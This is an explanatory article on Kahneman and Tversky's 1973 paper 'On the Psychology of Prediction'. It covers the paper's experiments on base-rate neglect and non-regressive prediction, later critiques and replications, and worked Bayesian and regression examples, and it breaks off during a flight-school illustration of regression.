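# Kahneman and Tversky's "On the Psychology of Prediction" (1973) and the illusion of validity

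## What the 1973 paper claimed and how it tested the claim

*On the Psychology of Prediction*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, appeared in *Psychological Review* in July 1973. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people use resemblance to predict things they cannot yet know, such as a student's future field of study or a freshman's grades. Someone who reads a sketch of an orderly, unsociable student picks the field whose typical student is most like the sketch, and gives little thought to how many students that field has or how accurate the sketch is likely to be.

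Kahneman and Tversky use the term "representativeness" for how closely an outcome resembles the main features of the evidence. Predicting by representativeness is a heuristic, or mental shortcut. It often works fairly well, because the outcome that most resembles the evidence is often also the most likely. It goes wrong when something changes the likelihood of an outcome without changing the resemblance. One such factor is the base rate, or prior probability, which is how common an outcome is in the relevant group before anyone knows anything about the individual case. Another is the reliability of the evidence, which is how consistent a measurement would be if someone repeated it.

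The thesis combines two claims, that people order outcomes by resemblance and that they neglect base rates and the quality of the evidence. An experiment that supports one claim does not automatically support the other. A later review, *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, treats the neglect as conceptually distinct from representativeness, and adds that people who leave such factors out of a probability judgment do pay attention to them when they say how confident they are.

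### The authors and the paper's history

Kahneman and Tversky were at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and worked on the paper partly at the Oregon Research Institute. Kahneman shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics. According to Econlib's *Daniel Kahneman*, he did most of his important work with Tversky, who died in 1996. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) recounts how the partnership began with a disagreement. Tversky had been a postdoctoral fellow with Ward Edwards, the founder of research on behavioral decision making, whose experiments seemed to show that people revise their beliefs roughly as probability theory prescribes, but too cautiously. Kahneman invited Tversky to present this work at a seminar and did not believe the findings, in part because he knew how bad his own statistical intuitions were.

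Kahneman and Tversky's first joint paper, "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers" (1971), argued that people expect even a small sample to look like the population it came from. "Subjective Probability: A Judgment of Representativeness" (1972) named this heuristic representativeness and ended by rejecting Edwards's view, concluding that man "is not Bayesian at all" in weighing evidence. Those papers dealt mostly with samples and chance processes. The 1973 paper applied the idea to predictions about individual people.

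Kahneman and Tversky (1972) first issued *On the Psychology of Prediction* as an Oregon Research Institute research bulletin dated October 1972. *Psychological Review* received the manuscript on November 8. The opening experiments are nearly the same in both versions, including the correlations, though the bulletin swaps the sizes of two groups (69 and 65 people). The journal version also has a section on method that the bulletin's outline does not list, and this section contains the paper's account of its experimental designs. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) issued another bulletin, *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, in the month the journal article appeared. They wrote it for a conference in Rome. In 1974 they published a survey of their heuristics under the same title in *Science*, and that article made the work famous.

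### The statistical rules

A statistical prediction uses the base rate, the specific evidence about the case, and the expected accuracy of predictions from that kind of evidence. For a prediction of a student's field of study, these would be the share of students in each field, a personality sketch of the student, and how often guesses from such sketches are right. Kahneman and Tversky considered it a fundamental rule that expected accuracy determines how much weight to give the other two. The lower the expected accuracy, the closer the prediction should stay to the base rate.

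For categories, Bayes' rule makes this exact. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one outcome is true than if the other is. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) uses the example of a disease that affects 15% of people and a test that is right 80% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike. The prior odds of illness are 15 to 85. A positive result is four times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one (80% against 20%), so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, a probability of about 41%. Among 1,000 people, 120 of the 150 sick and 170 of the 850 healthy test positive, which gives the same probability. Many people answer 80% because they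 forget that the disease is rare.

Expected accuracy affects the prediction through the likelihood ratio. If the test were right 95% of the time, the ratio would be 19, and a positive result would raise the probability of illness from 15% to about 77%. If it were right half the time, the ratio would be 1, and the probability would stay at 15%.

For numbers the matching rule is regression. Kahneman and Tversky gave it in words: predictions should vary as much as the outcomes do when accuracy is perfect, not at all when accuracy is zero, and by something in between otherwise. In standard units, which count how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average, it becomes

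prediction = validity × score

Validity is the correlation between the predictor and the outcome. Multiplying the score by the validity minimizes the average squared error. If one predicts *b* times the score and the validity is *r*, that error is 1 − 2*br* + *b*², which is smallest when *b* equals *r*.

Suppose a student scores at the 90th percentile on a test whose validity for predicting grades is .30. If scores follow the bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying by .30 gives a predicted grade 0.38 standard deviations above the average, or about the 65th percentile. The prediction should be closer to the average than the score is, since at a validity of .30 the test accounts for only 9% of the variation in grades, and most of what raised this student's score has nothing to do with grades. A prediction that moves toward the average like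 this is called regressive, and some regression is correct whenever validity is below 1.

Reliability limits validity, because a test that gives the same person very different scores from one sitting to the next cannot correlate closely with anything else. In classical test theory, validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, so a test with a reliability of .49 can have a validity of at most .70. Predictions based on an unreliable score should therefore be more cautious, however impressive the score is.

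### Comparing judgments instead of marking them

It is hard to show from one answer that someone has broken these rules. Suppose a respondent reads a sketch and says the student is almost certainly in computer science. That answer is consistent with Bayes' rule if the respondent considers the sketch extremely strong evidence, and the experimenter cannot directly observe how strong the respondent considers it. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this problem by comparing the judgments of different groups.

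In the design Kahneman and Tversky labeled A-XY, two groups saw the same evidence (A) and answered different questions (X and Y). In one study, one group ranked fields of study by how similar a student called Tom W. was to the typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying them. In another study, one group rated how impressive a description of a freshman was, and another predicted the freshman's grades. Under the statistical rules, the predictions should be closer to the base rate or the average than the impressions are, because predicting an outcome involves uncertainty that judging a description does not. If people predict by representativeness, the two sets of answers should match. The design also measured resemblance separately, so the experimenters could not call whatever answer people gave "representative" after the fact.

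The AB-X design keeps the question (X) fixed and changes the information (A or B). Two groups judge whether the same sketches describe engineers or lawyers, but one is told that most people in the pool are engineers and the other that most are lawyers. The experimenters don't need to know how diagnostic a sketch is. If both groups read it the same way, its likelihood ratio is the same for both, so dividing one group's posterior odds by the other's cancels it and leaves the ratio of the prior odds, which the experimenters chose. In the numerical version, the groups get identical percentile scores, but each group's scores come from a source of different quality.

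Comparing two judgments also controls for people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, which they do even when merely translating numbers from one scale to another. An experimenter who instead compared predictions with actual outcomes would find the predictions bunched toward the middle and might mistake this tendency for an allowance for uncertainty.

A hypothetical example shows how the comparison removes this problem. Suppose a description strikes people as belonging at the 90th percentile, and general caution moves every answer a fifth of the way toward 50. The group that rates the description will say 82. The predicting group will also say 82 if it doesn't allow for uncertainty. If it does, and lowers its estimate to 65 before caution is applied, it will say 62. Caution lowers both groups' answers, so the answers differ only if the predicting group allowed for uncertainty. This holds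 only if caution is about equally strong for both questions, which Kahneman and Tversky assumed.

The A-XY design has a weakness in the studies of numbers. If the thesis is right, the groups should not differ, but small groups can fail to show a difference that exists. The AB-X comparison of base rates is less vulnerable to this problem because Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference that should appear, so one can see how far people's judgments fall short of it.

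The 1973 paper compared separate groups that were given different base rates. In *The study of statistical intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) wrote that when the same person sees a series of problems that differ only in the base rate, the person starts using it. They thought people took the variation as a hint, and cited a study by Baruch Fischhoff and Maya Bar-Hillel in which respondents began to use even irrelevant base rates because nothing else varied. But a difference between groups does not show whether people don't know a rule, which Kahneman and Tversky called an error of comprehension, or know it but fail to see that it applies, which they called an error of application. They also restated their early conclusions more modestly, writing that many adults lack generally valid intuitions about base rates and regression, but that it does not follow that people get every such problem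 wrong.

### Descriptions in place of experience

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged a limit to their 1973 findings, which is that people follow different rules of prediction when they learn from repeated feedback. Their own respondents relied on stereotypes and expectations they already had, made only a few judgments each, and never learned how any of the cases turned out. In most earlier research, people learned an unfamiliar relation over many trials with feedback, and they tended to make a series of guesses that resembled the series of outcomes. If a red light comes on in 70% of trials, a person who matches that pattern guesses red about 70% of the time and is right on 58% of trials. Guessing red every time would be right on 70%. Kahneman and Tversky still saw representativeness at work in both settings, because the guesses in the earlier research, taken as a whole, resemble the outcomes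 as a whole.

Lejarraga and Hertwig built a much larger argument on this difference. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach had reviewed more than 160 experiments, concluded that probability theory gives a good first approximation to human inference, and described man as an "intuitive statistician". Seven years later the *Science* article rejected that view. By August 2020 it had 15,159 citations in the Scopus database, compared with 497 for the 1967 review. Lejarraga and Hertwig think a change in how psychologists ran experiments helped cause this shift.

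Edwards's best-known task shows the older method. Participants imagine two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. A coin toss selects a bag. Participants then see 12 chips from it, one at a time, and after each chip they revise their estimate of the probability that the bag is the mostly red one. At the end they find out which bag it was, and the procedure repeats, often until they have made hundreds of estimates. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky turned this into a written problem in which respondents read about the complete sample and gave one answer. To see whether the contrast was typical, Lejarraga and Hertwig coded the experiments in the 1967 review and the 30 experiments in the four papers that Kahneman and Tversky published from 1971 to 1973.

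| Feature of the experiments | 1967 review | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Practice | 40% | 7% |
| Physical materials, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Problems about people, not objects | 3% | 78% |
| Median responses per participant | 77.5 | 3 |

Payment does not explain why the older and newer experiments reached conflicting conclusions, since 37% of the older ones and 33% of the newer ones used incentives. In the full set of 604 experiments, which included later work on Bayesian reasoning and on three other topics, written descriptions were the dominant format after 1974.

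The count shows that the methods changed. It is harder to tell whether this changed the conclusions about human reasoning, because the two traditions reported their results so differently that Lejarraga and Hertwig could not compare accuracy between them. They turned instead to newer experiments that vary the format directly. *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences* (Schulze and Hertwig, 2022) tested 100 children and 100 adults, and found that children who saw the statistics case by case did better than adults who read them in a description. For adults on Bayesian problems, Lejarraga and Hertwig cite an increase from 18% correct with descriptions to 79% with experience.

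These effects are large, but they do not fully support the older view. Edwards's participants also erred, though in the opposite direction, by staying too close to their starting odds. Lejarraga and Hertwig concede that bags of poker chips are not a natural setting, that experience brings its own biases (people tend to underweight rare events), and that the change of method is probably only one of the causes. Their argument limits how far the 1973 results generalize, but it gives no reason to doubt that people answer written problems in the way Kahneman and Tversky reported.

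Esponda and colleagues tested the remedy using the disease problem in neutral wording, with 200 rounds of feedback. One group was told the 15% base rate and the 80% accuracy at the start. More than half of its first answers ignored the base rate completely. The correct estimate after a positive result was 41%, but the group's average began at 64% and had fallen only to 54% by the last round. Another group was not given the two figures and had to learn from outcomes alone. Its average finished at 46%. This supports Lejarraga and Hertwig on the value of learning from experience, but it also shows that the error can persist through a great deal of experience once a description has prompted it.

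The cause seems to be misplaced confidence in the first answer. When the experimenters told people after round one that their answer was wrong, and changed nothing else, the average ended at 43%. When participants could make their answer final early and stop looking at results, only half of those who knew the two figures chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't know them.

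## Predicting categories and the neglect of base rates

### Tom W.

In the first experiment, people guessed what a graduate student named Tom W. was studying. A short sketch describes him as intelligent but not truly creative, with a need for order and tidy systems. His writing is dull and mechanical, apart from corny puns and flashes of science fiction. He has little sympathy for other people and does not enjoy their company, though he has a deep moral sense.

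Kahneman and Tversky gave three groups different tasks. The first group, 69 people, estimated the percentage of first-year American graduate students in each of nine fields without seeing the sketch. The second group, 65 people, read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to the typical student in each. The third group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in each. These students also learned that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom's last year of high school, using projective tests, in which a person interprets ambiguous material such as inkblots.

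| Field | Estimated share of students | Average rank for similarity | Average rank for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
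| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Judged likelihood correlated .97 with similarity and −.65 with the estimated base rates. The negative correlation is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the sketch happens to fit small fields, and similarity itself correlates about −.61 with the base rates in the table. But if the psychology students had given the base rates any real weight, their likelihood rankings should have correlated less negatively with the base rates than the similarity rankings did, and they didn't.

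These are correlations between group averages over only nine fields. Averaging hides disagreement, so a figure of .97 does not mean that each student's ranking followed similarity that closely. The paper does give one result about individuals, that more than 95% of the psychology students ranked computer science above humanities and education. The first group's estimates put the prior odds at about 3 to 1 in favor of humanities and education (20% against 7%), and Kahneman and Tversky note that the actual odds were higher still.

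Whether that ranking is an error depends on how strong the evidence is. Under Bayes' rule, computer science is the more likely field if the sketch is more than about three times as probable for a computer science student as for a student in humanities or education. That isn't absurd for a description like this one. Kahneman and Tversky answered that the respondents themselves thought little of such evidence. The psychology students' median estimate was that a first choice among the nine fields would be right 53% of the time if it were based on high school seniors' own reports of their interests and plans, but 23% of the time if it were based on projective tests. A person who always named humanities and education would be right about 20% of the time.

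This argument is good but incomplete, because 23% is an average over many students and one sketch can be more informative than most. A sketch that is four times as common among computer science students as among everyone else would raise the probability of computer science from 7% to 23%, which could be enough to make it the most likely field. But if every sketch were that informative, one that fitted a humanities student would raise the probability of humanities from 20% to 50%, and the overall success rate would be well above 23%. So the students' rankings fit their own estimate only if they considered Tom W.'s sketch unusually informative, and Kahneman and Tversky did not ask them whether they did.

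The 1972 bulletin also describes a follow-up. Right after ranking the fields, the psychology students read that Tom W. was at a school of education, training to teach handicapped children, and they wrote a brief theory to explain it. Only 24% mentioned the obvious explanation, that the sketch was wrong. Most students cited his competence or his deep moral sense, or proposed hidden motives such as a need to deal with inferiors. The wording of the task probably encouraged this, since students had to relate Tom W.'s personality to his choice of career, which presupposes that the sketch described his personality correctly.

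### Stating the accuracy of predictions

The argument about Tom W. relies on what respondents privately thought of projective tests. In another study, Kahneman and Tversky told respondents how accurate predictions were. Respondents read five short sketches of ninth-grade boys, supposedly written by a counselor after an interview, and learned that the five had been chosen at random from the boys who were now first-year graduate students. One group of 55 people read that students like themselves predicted correctly from such sketches in about 55% of cases. For another group of 50, the figure was 27%.

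The figures affected people's confidence. The high-accuracy group gave its top choices an average probability of .70 and the low-accuracy group .56, which is still twice the success rate that the low-accuracy group had just read. But the figures had no detectable effect on how people ranked the fields. Kahneman and Tversky correlated each person's rankings with the base rates. The correlations averaged .13 in the high-accuracy group and .16 in the low-accuracy group, whose rankings should have shifted clearly toward the base rates under the statistical rule. Since these are averages of individual correlations, they avoid the weakness of the Tom W. figures.

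For each of the five sketches, the correlation between average likelihood and average similarity was between .88 and .96. The correlation between average likelihood and base rates ranged from −.35 to .62, depending on whether the boy resembled students in large fields or small ones. For one sketch, the most common first choice was library science, which people thought had 3% of all graduate students.

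A sixth case, Don, came with no description. This time people used what they knew about the sizes of the fields, and the correlation with base rates rose to .74. So not knowing the base rates can't explain their answers to the other five cases.

### Engineers and lawyers

People in these studies had to supply the base rates from memory, whereas the engineer–lawyer experiment gave them in the instructions. Respondents read a cover story in which a panel of psychologists had interviewed and tested 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a description of each. They were told that they would see five of these descriptions, chosen at random. For each one, they gave the probability that the man was an engineer, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimates. This version was read by 85 people, and 86 others read that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

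One description was of Jack, a 45-year-old father of four who is conservative, careful and ambitious, takes no interest in politics, and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. With 70 engineers the prior odds are 7/3, and with 30 they are 3/7. Since the likelihood ratio cancels out when one compares the two groups, the ratio between their posterior odds should be

(7/3) ÷ (3/7) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44

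for every description. If the low-engineer group gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, its odds are 1, so the other group's odds should be 5.44. That is a probability of 5.44/6.44, or about 84%.

The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%. The difference was statistically significant, but for every description the gap between the two groups' median answers was closer to zero than to the gap Bayes' rule requires.

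Kahneman and Tversky wrote one of the five descriptions to contain no useful information. It describes Dick, who is 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. Since this fits an engineer and a lawyer equally well, the probability that Dick is an engineer should be 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The median answer was 50% in both. When the same people judged a man they knew nothing about, their medians were exactly 30% and 70%. The worthless description led them to ignore a base rate that they used correctly when they had no description. Some of them may have written 50% to mean "I can't tell", but they would still be ignoring the base rate.

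Kahneman and Tversky did not expect people to neglect base rates on every question. There is no clear stereotype of a fellowship winner, for example, so someone estimating a student's chance of winning would naturally think of a cutoff on a scale of ability. The percentage of students who win determines that cutoff. They predicted that people would use the base rate in such cases, and that very high or low base rates would have some effect even when stereotypes were clear.

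The bulletin has one more demonstration, the first version of what became known as the cab problem. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. Knowing only this, 36 people gave a median probability of 80% that the cab was Blue. Another 35 also read that a witness had identified the cab as Green, and that the witness had identified the color correctly four times out of five in a court's test. Their median probability that the cab was Blue was 20%.

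The figures are the same as in the disease problem, a 15% base rate and a source that is right 80% of the time, so the probability is again about 41% for Green and 59% for Blue. The median respondent answered 20%, the witness's error rate. Kahneman and Tversky saw no reason to think that a typical juror would do better. The problem has no personality sketch or stereotype, so it is evidence that people neglect base rates, but not that resemblance is the cause.

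### The debate over random draws

A base rate is informative about an individual only if that individual was drawn more or less at random from the group. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, argued that everyday guesses rarely meet this condition. Someone who guesses the profession of a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party should not start from the national share of men in each profession. The descriptions in the 1973 study were not randomly drawn either, because the experimenters wrote them to fit stereotypes or, in Dick's case, to fit none. A respondent who suspected this had some reason to disregard the base rate.

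Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore let people watch the draw. They tested 97 students at the University of Constance with six descriptions: Jack, Dick, and four real ones that friends of engineers and lawyers had written. About half of the students read the original instructions. The others saw ten sheets of paper, three or seven of them marked E for engineer and the rest L for lawyer. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the student drew one. (This draw was staged as well. Every sheet in an urn had the same description on it, so that all the students would judge the same six men.)

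The average answers of the low- and high-engineer groups were 9.8 points apart when students only read about the random draw and 17.3 points apart when they saw it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the base rate) to 1 (following Bayes' rule), this was an increase from .35 to .63. The change was greatest for Dick. Students who read about the draw gave 60% in the low-engineer group and 61% in the high-engineer group, much like the original respondents, while those who saw it gave 56% and 73%.

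Even the 9.8-point gap was about twice the one in 1973. Gigerenzer and colleagues thought this was because their real descriptions were less stereotyped. When the evidence is very strong, base rates matter little even to a perfect Bayesian. If a description fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the correct probabilities that the person is an engineer are 80% and 43% for the two groups. If it fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, they are 99% and 93%. An average gap of 5 points could thus come partly from strong evidence. But strong evidence does not explain the 1973 respondents' answers about Dick, where the gap should have been 40 points and was zero.

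In both conditions, about 41% of the students said they had reached their answers by first comparing the description with their image of engineers and lawyers, and considering the base rates only if that did not settle the matter. Of the students who read about the draw, 26% said they had relied on similarity alone, compared with 14% of those who saw it. In a second experiment, on soccer, people estimated the chance that a team had won a game, given its record for the season and the score at halftime. Fans make this kind of judgment every week, and the answers were indistinguishable from Bayesian ones.

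Gigerenzer (1991) went further and wrote that apparently stable errors of this kind can be made to disappear. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that the 1988 results did not show this. Even when the draw was visible, the answers to all six descriptions fell 6.5 to 15.5 points short of the Bayesian ones. In several other experiments, people drew the samples themselves, such as numbered balls from a bingo cage, and still gave the base rate too little weight. Kahneman and Tversky also cited a 1988 study by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, in which people diagnosed 250 patients one by one and found out each time whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. When people later estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

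Still, Kahneman and Tversky conceded in their 1996 reply that people generally underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them, whereas in 1973 they had written that people ordered the outcomes "with no regard for prior probabilities". They defined base-rate neglect to include both underweighting and ignoring base rates, and listed several changes that make people use the base rate more, such as giving it after the description or encouraging respondents to think like statisticians. Their position on stated base rates was by then close to that of Jonathan Koehler, whose 1996 review, *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, concluded that people almost always use base rates, to a degree that depends on the structure of the task and how they represent it. In *Issues for the next generation of base rate research*, his response to commentaries on the review, Koehler reported general agreement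 that a simple verdict about a base-rate fallacy was inappropriate.

One of those commentaries, Gigerenzer's *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, shows how much the form of a question can matter. Gigerenzer describes working out, on the way to an HIV test, what a positive result would mean. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, the test detected 99% of infections, and it gave a false alarm for 0.5% of healthy men. Few people can combine these percentages in their heads, but counts are easier. Of 10,000 men, two have the virus and will almost certainly test positive, and about 50 of the others will too, so the chance of infection after a positive test is 2 in 52, or about 4%. When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems in this form, about half of the answers were exactly right and reached by a Bayesian method. Counts help because they already include the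 base rate, so nobody has to remember to use it. The result therefore doesn't show that people would think to use a base rate that came separately.

Kahneman and Tversky defended the ranking studies, which they considered the most direct evidence that people predict by resemblance. Gigerenzer had dismissed the Tom W. study because nothing in its instructions suggested that Tom W. had been chosen at random. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the study with five sketches had explicitly mentioned random selection and had given the same result.

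### Jack in 2025

The largest retest of the engineer–lawyer problem in this literature is part of a survey of 2,058 American adults. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, showed each person only the description of Jack, with either 30 or 70 engineers in the pool. The average answer was 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70. About four weeks later the same people answered again, and the averages were 52% and 71%.

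Toubia and colleagues count this as a failure to replicate because they took the 1973 finding to be that the base rate makes no difference. The original paper did report a small difference of 5 points, but the difference here was 16 to 18 points, and it is hard to say that people who adjust their answers this much ignore the base rate. They still adjusted too little. If 52% is right with 30 engineers, the answer with 70 should be about 86%, so they made roughly half the adjustment they should have.

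A common way to describe such partial use, according to Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, is a single number that turns the prior down. In a form that goes back to the economist David Grether, the number is an exponent *w* on the prior odds:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^*w* × likelihood ratio

A person with *w* = 1 follows Bayes' rule, and one with *w* = 0 ignores the base rate. The ratio between the two groups' odds is 5.44^*w*, instead of the 5.44 that Bayes' rule gives. In the first 2025 survey the odds were 1.09 and 2.13, a ratio of 1.95, so *w* is .39. The same calculation works for the other published answers about Jack and Dick.

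| Description | With 30 engineers | With 70 engineers | Weight on the base rate (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick, 1973 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Dick, 1988, draw described | 60% | 61% | .03 |
| Dick, 1988, draw seen | 56% | 73% | .47 |
| Jack, 1988, draw described | 71% | 81% | .33 |
| Jack, 1988, draw seen | 64% | 80% | .45 |
| Jack, 2025, first survey | 52% | 68% | .39 |
| Jack, 2025, repeat | 52% | 71% | .46 |

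The weights are approximate. Apart from the 1973 medians, they come from averages over people who may have read the same sketch differently, which tends to make *w* look smaller than it is. The other descriptions may also partly explain the low figures for Dick. Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that people learn from vivid sketches to look for clues about personality, and keep looking when a sketch has none. In their data, people who read Dick's sketch first seemed to use the base rate more, but there were only four of them in each condition and the effect was not significant.

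For base rates stated in the question, "underweighted" is more accurate than "ignored". People shown Jack's description gave the base rate a third to a half of its proper weight, in samples 37 years apart. "Ignored" is accurate for Dick in the original experiment and for the median answer to the cab problem. It also fits the rankings of Tom W. and the five boys, where base rates had no visible influence. In those studies, no one mentioned the sizes of the fields before people made their predictions, and the answers about Don show that people knew the sizes but did not think to use them once they had a person to picture.

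## Predicting numbers and the failure to allow for regression

Neglecting the average when predicting numbers is like neglecting the base rate when predicting categories. The regression rule moves predictions toward the average, so at a validity of .30, the predictions' standard deviation is 30% of the outcomes'.

People who predict by resemblance don't allow for regression. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, gave the example of an editor who says that only one recent novel in twenty was more impressive than a new manuscript. Asked how well the book will sell, the editor will probably put it in the top 5% of sales. The editor would surely admit that book sales are hard to predict, but this doubt doesn't change which sales figure best matches the impression.

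### Impressions and predictions

In the 1973 paper, Kahneman and Tversky tested this with descriptions of college freshmen, supposedly written by a counselor after an interview. In one study each description was a list of five adjectives, such as intelligent, self-confident, well-read, hardworking and inquisitive. A group of 38 people estimated what percentage of the class had descriptions that suggested higher academic ability. Another 36 people predicted each student's grade point average and class standing at the end of the year. A second study used paragraph-long reports, which 37 people rated and 63 used to make predictions.

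The standard deviation of a person's answers averaged 25.7 percentile points for ratings of the adjectives and 24.0 for predictions from them. For the reports, the figures were 22.2 and 21.4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Predicted grades should be as spread out as the ratings only if prediction is perfect, because giving a student the same standing in both assumes a validity of 1. If five adjectives from an interview had a validity of .30, and ability and grades followed bell curves, the predictions should have had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But the result for the adjectives is hard to reconcile with a true reduction in spread of more than 4 or 5 points, and a validity of .30 would have called for a reduction of about 16.

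A 1972 master's thesis by Ruth Beyth, which Kahneman and Tversky summarize, makes it less likely that people took the two questions to mean the same thing. Beyth gave statistics students at the Hebrew University seven paragraphs, each describing one practice lesson by a student teacher. Some rated the lesson, some predicted how good the teacher would be five years later, and some did both. Even those who did both, and so saw both questions, made predictions that did not differ significantly from their ratings.

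### Three meanings for the same score

In another study, three groups predicted the grade point averages of ten hypothetical students from the same ten percentile scores, but Kahneman and Tversky told each group that the scores measured something different. They told one group that the scores were the students' grades as percentiles, so the group only had to convert them to another scale. They told another group that the scores came from a test of mental concentration. Good students tended to do well on this test, they said, but the same person could get quite different scores on different days, depending on mood and sleep. They told the last group that the scores came from a test of sense of humor, and that students who did well on it tended to have higher grades but it could not predict grades with high accuracy.

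| What the score measured | People | Average predicted grade | Standard deviation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 32 | 2.27 | .91 | .030 |
| Mental concentration | 37 | 2.35 | .87 | .029 |
| Sense of humor | 35 | 2.46 | .69 | .022 |

The slope is how much the predicted grade rises for each percentile point. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, predictions rose by 1.8 grade points when the scores were grades, 1.7 when they measured concentration and 1.3 when they measured humor. The people who saw grades were only converting them from percentiles to grade points, so dividing another group's slope by theirs gives the validity the scores would need for that group's predictions to have been right.

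For mental concentration this is about .97. Validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, so the test would have needed a reliability of at least .93, but the instructions had described a test whose results changed with a night's sleep. For humor the figure is about .70, which reflects some regression but far too little for a test that supposedly could not predict grades accurately.

Kahneman and Tversky had expected the humor group's predictions to regress somewhat. People think of concentration as a form of academic ability, so a high score on a concentration test suggests high grades to them, however unreliable the test is. A good sense of humor suggests high grades less strongly. But only the humor group was told outright that accurate prediction was impossible, so some of its members may have taken that warning into account. The study can't separate these two explanations.

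The average prediction also rose as the evidence got weaker, from 2.27 to 2.46. The difference between concentration and humor was significant, and Kahneman and Tversky reported the same tendency in many studies. They called it leniency, meaning that people predict more generously when they know less about a student. Regression would not produce this rise, since it lowers high predictions and raises low ones.

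### The officer selection board

Professionals who knew that their predictions had low validity made the same mistake. The Israeli Army's Officer Selection Board tested and observed candidates for several days and normally rated them on a 7-point scale. For Kahneman and Tversky's study, the board's experienced officers also predicted the final grade that each successful candidate would get in officer training school. In more than 200 cases, the predicted grades had almost exactly the same distribution as the actual grades, except that the officers predicted too few failures. They predicted the two highest grades as often as candidates received them. Yet the officers were well aware of research that put the validity of their predictions at only about .20 to .40.

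The predictions should have varied 20% to 40% as much as the actual grades. Suppose that grades follow a bell curve and one cadet in ten gets a top grade. An officer with a validity of .40 who applied the regression rule would predict a top grade for fewer than one candidate in a thousand.

The error matters if the aim is to get close to the actual grades. On a scale where predicting the average grade for everyone has an average squared error of 1, predictions as spread out as the grades have an error of 2 − 2*r*, where *r* is the validity. At a validity of .30 this is 1.4, so the officers would have done better if they had ignored what they saw and predicted the average grade for every candidate. Properly regressed predictions would have had an error of .91. But regression doesn't change the order of the candidates as long as the evidence about each is equally good, so an army that only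 wanted to pick the most promising half would have picked the same people either way.

### Explaining regression away

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people do not expect regression where it is bound to occur, and that when they notice it they invent causes for it. They tested whether people expect it by giving a problem to psychology graduate students, who had all studied statistics. In the problem, a randomly chosen person has scored 140 on a standard IQ test, and the score is the sum of the person's true IQ and a random error. The students gave a low estimate that they were 95% sure the true IQ exceeded, and a high estimate that they were 95% sure it fell below. Of the 108 who answered, 73 chose estimates equally far from 140. Another 24 allowed for regression by centering their estimates below 140, and 11 mistakenly centered theirs above it.

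The correct bounds depend on the reliability of the test. Suppose it is .90, and that scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best guess keeps 90% of the distance from the average:

100 + .90 × (140 − 100) = 136

The standard deviation of true IQs among people who score 140 is 15 × √(.90 × .10) = 4.5. The bounds are 1.645 standard deviations on either side of 136, or about 129 and 143. The lower bound is 11 points below the observed score, and the upper bound is only 3 points above it.

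The reason is that high true scores are rare. A person with a true IQ of 135 needs 5 points of good luck to score 140, and one with a true IQ of 145 needs 5 points of bad luck. Both are equally likely, but under these assumptions about seven times as many people have a true IQ of 135 as have one of 145. Most students knew that the score contained an error, since they gave a range, but they assumed the error was as likely to have helped as hurt. Their training may have encouraged this, because textbooks on testing often show how to draw a symmetric band around the observed score.

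The tendency to invent causes appears in a problem drawn from one author's experience. Instructors at a flight school had followed psychologists' advice and praised every well-executed maneuver. They reported that the advice was wrong, because pilots they praised for a difficult maneuver usually did worse on the next one. Kahneman and Tversky asked the graduate students how a psychologist should reply. None of the students mentioned regression, and they suggested instead that praise might not work on pilots or might make them overconfident. Some doubted that the instructors had observed correctly.

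A hypothetical pilot illustrates what the instructors were seeing. The pilot's skill is worth 6 points per landing. Luck adds 2 points, subtracts 2 or changes nothing, each a third of the time, and nothing the instructor says has any effect.

- After a landing worth 8, the instructor praises the pilot. The next landing is worth 8, 6 or 4, so it is worse two times out of three and never better.
- After a landing worth 4, the instructor shouts. The next landing is better two times out of three and never worse.

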